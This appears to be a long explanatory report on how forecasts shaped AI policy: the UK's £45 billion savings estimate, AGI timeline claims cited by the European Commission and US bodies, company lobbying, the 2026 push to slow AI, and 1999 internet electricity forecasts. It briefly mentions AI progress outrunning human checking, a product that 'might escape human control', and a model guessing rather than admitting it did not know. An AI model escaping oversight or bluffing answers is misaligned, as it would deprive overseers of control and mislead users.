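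Laura Gilbert, who had been the first director of data science at 10 Downing Street and had set up the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, was more favourable. In March 2025 she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she had seen the methodology behind some of the estimates. It was "perfectly good", she said, "but of course it is a guess" (*Digital centre of government*, 2025). Multiplying pay by the share of work that software might do is a sensible way to get a rough size for the opportunity, but it can't identify which savings are worth pursuing. Gilbert said that some gains were easy, but that many others would take a skilled team a year and a half to save 1%, when the team could be doing something more useful. She wanted ministers to choose 15 to 25 projects, evaluate each one and set a target based on those.

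Gilbert had left Downing Street that January. When she gave evidence, she was running an AI programme for the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology and still advising DSIT one day a week, as she told the MPs at the start. By September 2026 she was the Blair Institute's senior director of AI, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026).

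### Why the totals resemble each other

| Estimate | Annual figure | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute and Faculty, May 2024 | £40 billion, averaged over five years | AI automates a third of staff tasks, phased in from 2025 |
| Tony Blair Institute, July 2024 | £41 billion, or £37 billion after costs | AI saves a sixth of staff time and the government cuts jobs to match |
| Public First for Google | £38 billion by 2030 | Widespread use of generative AI |
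| DSIT, January 2025 | Over £45 billion | Software does all routine tasks and 10% of others, with £10 billion more from online services and compliance |

Gilbert mentioned that several organisations, one of them inside government, had come up with roughly the same figure. The four totals are not independent measurements, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it appears. The Institute based its May figure on the government's own 2023 analysis, which a DSIT minister cited again in 2026 in the same answer as the £45 billion. No published document shows that DSIT derived its figure from the Institute's, or that Google's consultants derived theirs from either. Similar methods could explain the resemblance. Connected by Data described the principle as "high percentages of very large numbers are very large numbers", and multiplying a very large pay bill by a plausible share of automatable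 work gives tens of billions of pounds.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, counted about 143 million complex, repetitive government transactions a year and judged 84% of them highly automatable. Saving one minute on each would free about 1,200 person-years of work. At an administrative assistant's salary of £24,000, that is worth about £29 million, less than a thousandth of the estimated £45 billion. A real system might save much more than a minute, but the time saved would have to be measured.

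AI vendors could then cite the government. Microsoft described the use of AI for lesson plans, emails and record-keeping as part of the government's effort to "achieve £45 billion in savings". Readers of this description would have no reason to think of the assumptions about routine tasks behind the figure.

### Saving time and saving money

DSIT's phrase "savings and productivity benefits" covers both lower spending and more productive staff, but only lower spending returns money to the Treasury. Suppose ten clerks cost an office £400,000 a year, and new software saves each of them a tenth of the day. That time is worth £40,000, but the office saves the money only if it employs nine clerks instead of ten. If it keeps all ten and they answer letters sooner, the public gets a better service but spending does not fall.

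The Institute's data imply an average cost of about £48,000 for a full-time worker, so £36 billion would pay for 750,000 of them. Davies thought that cash savings of around £45 billion would need large cuts in staff or investment, and found it more plausible that services could improve by that much on existing budgets. The Blair Institute calculated that taking the savings as cash would mean cutting around a million public sector jobs, and presented spending the money on more frontline staff as an alternative.

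Connected by Data expected most public bodies to use the gains to provide faster service, because so many have backlogs. Some apparent waste is also useful. Connected by Data relays one account of general practitioners who turned down a system to reduce missed appointments because they used the empty slots to catch up when other appointments ran late.

The Treasury left the £45 billion out of the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for the following years. Asked why, Darren Jones, then chief secretary to the Treasury, said it was a long-term estimate of potential benefits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Departments instead published efficiency plans with the review. Davies put the total savings in these plans at £8 billion or £9 billion, about a fifth of the headline figure, and considered that much more reasonable. About three-quarters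 of the plans mentioned AI, but they did not set out what each initiative would save. The health department's plan, for example, relied on lower staff turnover and sickness but did not explain how the department would achieve either.

British officials treated the £45 billion forecast more cautiously in their accounts than in their speeches. An error in it would not have left a hospital short of money. The forecast did influence the case for the digital programme, and Parliament still had no means of testing the figure. In May 2025 a peer asked DSIT to publish the figure's breakdown by department, the part that would release cash, and the investment required. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Jones referred the questioner to the review, although it contained no such breakdown.

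### Minutes in practice

The best evidence the government had on time savings came from trials of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. In the largest, around 20,000 civil servants used it in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6% of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes, while the Blair Institute's £41 billion estimate requires saving almost 17%. A smaller trial at the Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

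Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, questioned the "curiously specific" figure of 26 minutes in March 2026. In his letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), he asked the Cabinet Office how researchers had calculated it, whether the sample was representative and whether they had left out any tasks. He also asked whether the benefits would exceed the cost of licences, training, security and maintenance. People who volunteer for a trial may like the tool, and few of them time their emails, so their estimates of the time saved may be inaccurate.

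The trials tested an assistant from 2024, and AI systems can now complete much longer pieces of office work on their own. The share of tasks that AI could do has probably risen since the Institute used GPT-4 to estimate it, as its researchers expected. Clifton-Brown's questions about cost still apply, though, and better models don't make an old benefits database easier to connect to.

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies AI's effects on society, published a briefing on how to judge claims about AI productivity. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, reports the institute's warning that one estimate can contribute to decisions to spend billions, replan thousands of jobs and commit the government to a technology for years. Eichler (2026), in *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims*,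 adds that most of the studies the institute reviewed focused narrowly on time or cost. They often left out service quality, staff wellbeing, fairness between groups of people and the cost of introducing the system. These omissions can hide losses. For example, a study that measures only call length will record a success if a call centre halves the length of each call but people ring back twice.

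### "An estimate of opportunity"

Two weeks after the briefing, the government gave its clearest account yet of what the £45 billion meant. Baroness Lloyd, a DSIT minister, told the House of Lords in a written answer that it was "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving". Kyle had announced the figure 16 months earlier without that caveat. The answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026), also gives the gain as "up to" £45 billion, where DSIT had originally put it at "over" £45 billion.

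The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Rewiring the state* on 3 June 2026. The report lists hype as one of four barriers to better digital services, along with old computer systems, dependence on a few suppliers and reliance on foreign technology. Its example of hype is the "supposed" £45 billion in savings. The MPs argued that such projections damage the government's credibility and demoralise civil servants, who learn that "over-optimism, rather than achievement and honesty, will be rewarded". They supported modernising services but found no clear plan for it and no overall measures of progress.

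In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, the department that had produced the figure, merging it with the business and trade department and moving responsibility for digital policy to the culture department. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the change left it unclear which department would house the Government Digital Service, the team meant to deliver much of the programme.

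The Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) described the government's reply to its report on 22 October. Ministers agreed to develop a strategy for reducing dependence on single suppliers and promised a plan by the end of the year for a task force on old systems. They did not take up the proposal for a chief digital officer with the rank of a department's top civil servant. They also declined to publish each department's annual spending on digital projects, without which nobody can calculate the programme's net savings. The government's financial systems could not produce the figures, and ministers said only that they would consider improving this over time.

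## Company timelines for advanced AI in government planning, 2023 to 2026

While British officials were estimating what AI could save in government offices, the heads of AI companies were telling governments to expect a much larger change within a few years, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, though definitions vary. People can eventually check these forecasts because they include dates, but governments have to act before then, and the dates affect how much time they think they have.

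Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee in May 2023, six months after his company released ChatGPT, that AI could do serious harm. He proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By late 2026 he was asking for limits again. He consistently expected AI to become extremely powerful, even as his policy recommendations changed.

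### Human reasoning "next year"

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued for a more flexible EU budget (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She objected that officials had to commit 90% of the current budget at the start, and used AI as her example of how fast the world changes. When governments negotiated that budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She then moved on to storms, floods and heatwaves.

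Her argument did not depend on the date. She wanted flexibility because nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, whereas a confident forecast for 2026 is, if anything, a reason to plan the spending in advance. The Commission also had an interest in flexibility, since it would gain discretion over any money that governments did not commit at the start.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the sentence. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Altman, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal.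 The ICCL noticed that a link in the reply pointed to an address associated with ChatGPT. It complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used a chatbot to write a public document without disclosing it.

On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). In the passages of their letter quoted in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they called the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also objected that the Commission, whose staff have to regulate these companies, had repeated the remarks without checking them. More than 200 people signed within a week.

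The signatories named the three executives but not Bengio, who does not run an AI company and has spent recent years warning about the technology's dangers. His presence on the Commission's list makes its sourcing somewhat better than the letter suggested. But the other three people on the list ran companies whose sales depended on high expectations of AI, and "professional knowledge" is too vague to check.

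The executives' predictions also differed. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Huang had said in March 2024 that AI might pass any test a person can within five years, or by 2029. Von der Leyen's "next year" matches the early end of Amodei's range but omits his qualification.

A Commission spokesperson answered that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in 2026. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the explanation that responsible planning "is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios". That is a sensible way to plan, but von der Leyen had mentioned only one scenario, and her words "we expect this to happen" were a forecast. The critics also paraphrased her inaccurately. She had said that AI would "approach"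 human reasoning, but in MLex's summary of their complaint, AI reaches it.

### Better evidence was available

The Commission could have supported a similar sentence without quoting AI vendors. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a study of the length of software tasks that AI could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The task length at which models succeeded half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years, reaching roughly an hour. At that rate, three more doublings would take it to a full working day by December 2026.

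A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024, would also have been useful. The combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date for the same question had been 2060. So the "around 2050" that von der Leyen presented as outdated was still close to the middle of expert opinion, at least for this more demanding milestone. The 13-year shift in one year was also much better evidence than a date for her real point, that AI forecasts are unstable.

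An international panel of experts led by Bengio had reported in January 2025 that specialists disagreed about how fast AI would advance. The Commission could also have asked its own Scientific Advice Mechanism, which provides independent evidence to the EU institutions. ALLEA's *We Need a New European Institute for AI in Science* reports that the mechanism's experts had advised commissioners the previous year, but on how to use AI in research.

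### AGI in the AI Continent plan

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), a document about funding published six weeks before the speech, said that the next generation of leading models was expected to bring a leap in capabilities towards AGI, "matching human capabilities". The passage does not name who expected this and has no footnote.

It introduces the case for AI gigafactories, computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors each. Europe's best public supercomputers for AI had up to 25,000. The Commission wanted to mobilise €20 billion in public and private money for up to five gigafactories. Kris Shrishak of the ICCL and Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin, both critics of the speech, connected the two texts in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) and argued that the Commission was building company executives' speculation into policy.

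The AGI forecast was part of the case for Europe's €20 billion programme of computing centres. If AGI were decades away, Europe would have less reason to build on this scale in a hurry. But the plan also cited Europe's dependence on foreign computing and the needs of its researchers, and a centre that companies and universities fill with ordinary work could pay for itself without AGI. Officials did not estimate how much of the spending depended on each reason, so nobody can tell how much smaller the programme should have been if the forecast was wrong.

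By May 2026 business leaders were criticising the gigafactory programme for slow progress and too little money, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission chief eyes new AI envoy*. Von der Leyen had just suggested an envoy for industrial AI at a meeting of European chief executives. She chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former co-chief executive of the software company SAP who had also chaired the Siemens supervisory board. Executives from both companies had helped to write European technology plans in the 1990s and 2010s. In June a group of organisations asked her to revoke the appointment, arguing in The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026) that nothing could mitigate his conflicts of interest. Snabe kept the post and delivered his plan on 30 November. It proposes ten measures to 2030, including changes to taxation and the welfare state, and describes the next 12 to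 18 months as critical, according to Gaveas (2026) in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*.

### What happened in 2026

Von der Leyen's forecast has turned out much better than its sources. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November AI produced a proof that VP differs from VNP, a central question in the theory of computation, and mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. LessWrong user djbinder reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) that 32 of the 100 open problems mathematicians discussed most had been resolved in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

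Very good mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for decades, so it is hard to deny that AI now approaches human reasoning in mathematics. METR's trend also held up, because leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The same models still fail at things most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 such questions. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every slightly altered version of a question. Most of the errors came from misreading images. In a November test by the firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's best public model also guessed at 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly.

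Whether the forecast came true depends on what "human reasoning" means. A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could normally also read a diagram consistently, but AI's abilities don't always go together in this way. AI has more than approached human reasoning if the phrase means solving hard problems by argument. If it means judgement reliable enough for an employer to leave someone alone with a task, AI is close in some kinds of work and further away in others, though the word "approach" is loose enough to cover both meanings.

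The scientists who signed the letter stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, according to CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. METR's data had been public for eight months by then, and in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These data were evidence that human-level reasoning was imminent, though not proof.

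Their complaint about the sources still stands, because officials have to judge a source before they know the outcome. If a water-meter salesman tells a minister in spring that a drought is coming, and she believes him without checking the reservoirs, she is merely lucky if the summer turns out dry. In 2024, Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, said that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Amodei's early date came from the same kind of source, and only evidence from outside the companies could have helped an official choose between the two forecasts.

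### Aschenbrenner's essay and a Manhattan Project for AGI

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of about 165 pages that made the most detailed public argument in the United States for a short timeline. He called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. Aschenbrenner had worked on safety research at OpenAI until the company dismissed him that April.

Aschenbrenner reasoned from "effective compute", the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. He expected calculation to increase roughly a thousandfold between 2023 and 2027, at the upper end of his range, and better methods to add a hundredfold gain, for a combined 100,000-fold increase. He judged that an increase of about that size had separated GPT-2, a 2019 model he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student.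 He concluded that another such increase should produce something like an expert researcher, and that hundreds of millions of copies could then do AI research and compress a decade of progress into about a year.

Outside data supported the first step of Aschenbrenner's argument. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or 250- to 600-fold over four years, which is within his range. His comparison with school years is much weaker, because GPT-4 already knew more law than any high-school student and made mistakes that no preschooler would. The internet traffic claim of the 1990s also rested on real growth, but people projected it too far forward. The trend Aschenbrenner relied on continued, and with a year left his timeline looks better than most forecasts made in 2024.

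Leopold Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in being believed. The website for his essay "Situational Awareness" disclosed that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, backed by Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The fund, also called Situational Awareness, bought shares in companies that would supply the AI boom. It managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025 and gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, the Wall Street Journal reported. These gains are no evidence that he misled readers, since an investor can profit from a correct forecast even if no one in government hears it. But he also predicted that the US government would take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and he urged Washington to treat AGI as a race with China. Public spending on that race would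 raise the value of much of what his fund owned.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose 12 members are appointed by congressional leaders, formally made a similar proposal. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as a system better than the sharpest human minds at every task. Under its plan, the government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Defense Department would give their supplies its highest priority.

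One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. He told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely found little evidence in the commission's report that the Chinese government was doing so. Aschenbrenner's essay also makes the Manhattan Project comparison, but it was common in Washington by then, so the commissioners may not have taken it from him.

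If AGI gives whoever builds it first a lasting military advantage, and if it is only a few years away, a country that waits for proof may lose. Opponents of a declared American programme accepted much of this argument. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that such a programme would push China to sabotage it or start its own. Schmidt, who had chaired the earlier national commission on AI, had large AI investments, and Wang ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. Both sides included people with financial interests in the industry, so a reader could not settle the question by asking who stood to gain.

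The government has not adopted the proposal in the form the commission wanted. In November 2025 President Trump started the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency, but its purpose is to use AI and federal data for scientific research. Congress had been asked to fund a race to develop AI, but the defence authorisation law of December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study where advanced AI, including AGI, was heading.

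### The company submissions and the AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the White House asked the public what a national AI plan should contain and received more than 10,000 comments. Anthropic and OpenAI both replied in March. Anthropic told officials to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It cited Amodei's essay for this forecast but left out his caveat that powerful AI could take much longer. OpenAI gave no date for AGI, but it opened by saying that the American industry was approaching AGI and that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

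Trump's officials published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. Its lead authors included David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the president on AI.

| Proposal | OpenAI, March 2025 | Anthropic, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power for data centres | Asked | Asked | Included |
| More use of AI in government | Asked | Asked | Included |
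| Testing of powerful models for national security risks | Offered to take part voluntarily | Asked | Included |
| Federal help to sell American AI abroad | Asked | Not a main request | Included |
| Official data on AI's effect on jobs | Not a main request | Asked | Included |
| Relief from state AI laws | Asked | Not a main request | Partly: agencies may weigh a state's rules when awarding money |
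| Tighter control of chip exports | Wanted controls that also promoted American sales | Asked, including for Nvidia's H20 chip | Partly: better enforcement, no ban on the H20 |
| A right to train AI on copyrighted works | Asked | Not a main request | Absent |
| Government purchases only of AI without "ideological bias" | Not a main request | Not a main request | Included |

Counted by topic, OpenAI and Anthropic did well in the plan, but many others wanted the same things. President Biden had told agencies in January 2025 to offer federal land for data centres, before either company wrote. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also wanted relief from state laws, and a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits had been lobbying Congress to keep the government's model testing body. The plan strongly encouraged open models, which anyone can download and modify, and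 Meta and smaller developers had pressed for that harder than OpenAI or Anthropic.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not give AI companies everything they had asked for. OpenAI had requested protection in copyright disputes, but more than 400 actors, musicians and other artists wrote in to oppose it, and officials left copyright out of the plan. Anthropic wanted Nvidia's H20 chip kept out of China. The government had restricted sales in April, but about a week before the plan appeared it told Nvidia that it would allow them again. On 1 July, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump came closer to the industry's wishes in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

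The plan gives no date for AGI, so it did not adopt the companies' timelines in the way that the information superhighway strategy had adopted the $300 billion sales forecast. It did adopt the idea of a race, and its full title begins *Winning the Race*. Sacks and his colleagues had little need for OpenAI to tell them about competition with China, which Schmidt's commission had made the centre of its 2021 report.

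### The plan to slow down

Until 2026, company forecasts mostly supported policies to build AI faster. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. It launched with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Soon afterwards, Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

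On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of building more capable AI, so that progress may outrun people's ability to check it. He urged rival laboratories to slow down, let outside evaluators work inside them, and seek an exemption from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to limit output. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed a few days later, arguing that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely.

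Von der Leyen took up the idea on 16 September, telling the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was time to slow down. She said that if the people developing the technology believed this, "then we should be too" (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, 2026). She offered to bring the laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could support them. Sixteen months earlier she had relied on Amodei and Altman for her view of how fast AI was advancing, and she now relied on company heads for what to do about it. The Commission already had legal powers over the same models, so it could have requested test results and based the speech on them. Members of the Parliament gave her vision a mixed response, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the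 EU* (2026).

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei called for a law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a day of appeals that looked coordinated, and *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reprinted its details. Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next. It would also let the government block training or a release. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applied a 14-day version of the wait internally.

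The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for laboratories to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for international action.

### The charge of "regulatory capture"

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). In October, he had criticized a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and he warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

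He has a point about the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. If the leading companies have kept multiplying that by four or five every year, their newest models now use more than a hundred times as much. Computing is also getting cheaper for everyone else, so a fixed threshold that once applied only to the leaders will eventually apply to ordinary companies, whose models are much less dangerous and who can less easily afford auditors. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold each year or exempting firms below a certain revenue.

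The broader accusation does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress has not enacted Amodei's plan and policy has not shifted. Sacks was predicting capture, as Richard Olney did in 1892. Sacks also had interests at stake, as the New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still held hundreds of technology investments, many in companies connected to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest.

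Amodei's interests are larger and easier to see. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares on the strength of a $30 trillion "addressable market", an estimate of potential sales about as large as the annual output of the United States. The company went public on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay. A forecast of danger can also work as advertising, since a product that might escape human control must be very capable. An antitrust exemption would let the leading companies agree on things that competitors normally may not discuss.

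The proposed 90-day wait would affect companies differently depending on whether the law covered them. If a laboratory needs six months to build each new model, the wait would lengthen that to nine, and it would complete four models in three years instead of six. If every competitor also had to wait, the leader would keep its lead and nobody could overtake it by being less careful, which would benefit Anthropic. A foreign competitor that ignored the rule would still build six models and gain two generations. The plan would therefore protect Anthropic from American competitors but expose it to Chinese ones, and would delay each of its own products by three months. A company seeking only profit would be unlikely to design such a plan, but because Anthropic would also benefit, the plan isn't a sacrifice either.

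*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) called Trump's claim that AI needs no regulation foolish, but opposed letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. Officials in Washington were not inclined to let them. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that officials there increasingly saw AI leaders as a political liability, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) found that the November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

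Forecasts of danger are also harder to check afterwards than von der Leyen's forecast. If Congress imposes the wait and no disaster follows, Amodei can credit the law and Sacks can reply that there was never any danger. The evidence has to come earlier, from tests on the models. Amodei's plan would at least produce some of this evidence, because outside evaluators would see systems the companies have not released. How useful the evidence was to a government would depend on who chose and paid the evaluators, and on whether they could publish a result the company disliked.

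## Electricity forecasts for computing, in 1999 and from 2023 to 2026

The AI companies that expected powerful systems within a few years also told the US government how much electricity those systems would need. Officials had heard a similar forecast in 1999, a year after the Commerce Department published the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days.

### "Dig more coal"

On 31 May 1999 Forbes ran "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber, of the free-market Manhattan Institute, and Mark Mills, an energy consultant. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprinted the article with the argument it started between Mills and Lovins, an energy analyst. Huber and Mills wrote that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. They estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity and all computing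 used 13%, and thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the digital economy within a decade.

Mills had calculated the figures in a report for the Greening Earth Society. The coal-centred Western Fuels Association funded the group, according to RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*. If the internet ran on coal, limits on coal would seem to restrict the internet too.

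For each of eight kinds of equipment, Mills multiplied the number of machines by their power and their hours of use. For example, he counted 33,000 large computers at internet companies and assumed that each drew 250 kilowatts all year, half of it for cooling. That makes 72 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 72 billion kilowatt-hours. The eight kinds together came to 295 TWh, the 8% in the article. Mills then added five percentage points for other computers. *Sorry, Wrong Number* (Koomey, Calwell and colleagues, 2002) attributes this addition to a misreading of a 1996 article that Jonathan Koomey co-wrote.

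The forecast that computing would use half the grid's electricity was not based on such a count. Mills reasoned that spending on the equipment was growing so fast that the growth would outweigh any gains in efficiency.

### The Berkeley recalculation

Koomey worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an Energy Department lab. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked his group to check Mills's report, and Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) went through it line by line in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*. They noted that a new IBM mainframe had a rated power of 6.4 kilowatts. Machines typically draw about half their rated power, so the group started with 3.2 kilowatts, multiplied by four to include attached equipment, and added 50 percent for cooling. This gave 19.2 kilowatts, less than a tenth of Mills's figure.

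| Equipment | Mills, TWh a year | Berkeley, TWh a year | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computers at internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts each, not 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Mills had counted websites, and one server can hold dozens |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Calculated from electricity used per minute of calls |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts each, not 1,000 |
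| Home computers | 31 | 5.0 | 200 watts each, and seven hours online a week, not 12 |
| Routers on the internet | 16 | 4.8 | 300 watts each, not 1,000 |
| Routers in local networks | 8 | 0.4 | 50 watts each, not 1,000 |
| Manufacturing the equipment | 29 | 6.0 | At most 300 kilowatt-hours per computer, a fifth of Mills's figure |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

Some of these corrections were also guesses. Nobody knew how many websites an average server held, so Koomey and his colleagues assumed five. They called the memo preliminary and did not examine Mills's forecast of growth. But even if the true total were twice their estimate, the internet would have used only about 2% of the country's electricity.

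Mills told Congress that the memo was "embarrassingly shoddy" and that his critics saw only the computer on the desk, when most of the internet's equipment was out of sight in the network. The table does not support this defence, because the Berkeley group cut his estimate for large computers, web servers and telephone exchanges, which are all out of sight, from 167 TWh to about 12.

The EPA, which paid for the recalculation, was not neutral either, since one of its working papers suggested that information technology might reduce energy use and so make climate policy cheaper. But other evidence supported the recalculation. Koomey's *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000) put all office, telecommunications and network equipment at about 3% of American electricity use, including the power used to manufacture the equipment. Roth, Goldstein and Kleinman's *Energy Consumption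 by Commercial Office and Telecommunication Equipment* reported that the consultancy Arthur D. Little had counted about 40 types of commercial equipment separately and arrived at 2.7% for 2000. National electricity sales had also grown more slowly since 1995, when internet use took off, than in the decade before.

A reader could have tested the forecast that computing would take half of American electricity without knowing anything about computers. If total use in 1999 is set at 100 units, computing used 13 by Mills's count and everything else used 87. The official forecast implied a total of about 120 units in 2010, so if computing took half, 60 would be left for everything else. Homes, factories and shops would have had to cut their use by almost a third while the number of households and industrial output both grew. Koomey and colleagues did this calculation in 2002 and concluded that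 the people who had accepted the forecast about computing had not done it.

### Kyoto, California and 1,900 power plants

In February 2000 a House subcommittee held a hearing on what the internet meant for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The transcript, the House Committee on Government Reform's *Kyoto and the Internet* (2000), contains two forecasts from interested parties and one independent forecast. Paul Ryan, who opened the hearing, asked whether the digital economy would sweep the treaty "into the dust bin of history" by raising demand for power. Mills expected a surge in demand. Joseph Romm, a former Energy Department official who favoured the treaty, argued that the internet was saving energy and would continue to.

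Jay Hakes ran the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. He told the subcommittee that electricity use would probably grow by about 1.5% a year and that neither argument had persuaded him to change the forecast. Home computers used about 2% of household electricity. He added that when he listened to music on his computer, he used his stereo less, and the stereo drew more watts.

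The 8% figure spread anyway. Five investment banks repeated Huber and Mills's numbers in reports to clients, and a mutual fund used the forecast of half the grid in an advertisement. Two publications credited the 8% to 13% range, or something near it, to the EIA, whose head had testified against it. In September 2000 George W. Bush, then running for president, said that the equipment needed to power the internet used 8% of the country's electricity, according to Interactive Week. California had blackouts that winter, and newspapers there blamed the internet. Berkeley Lab's *Data center energy use* (2002) called that explanation one of the biggest misconceptions about the crisis.

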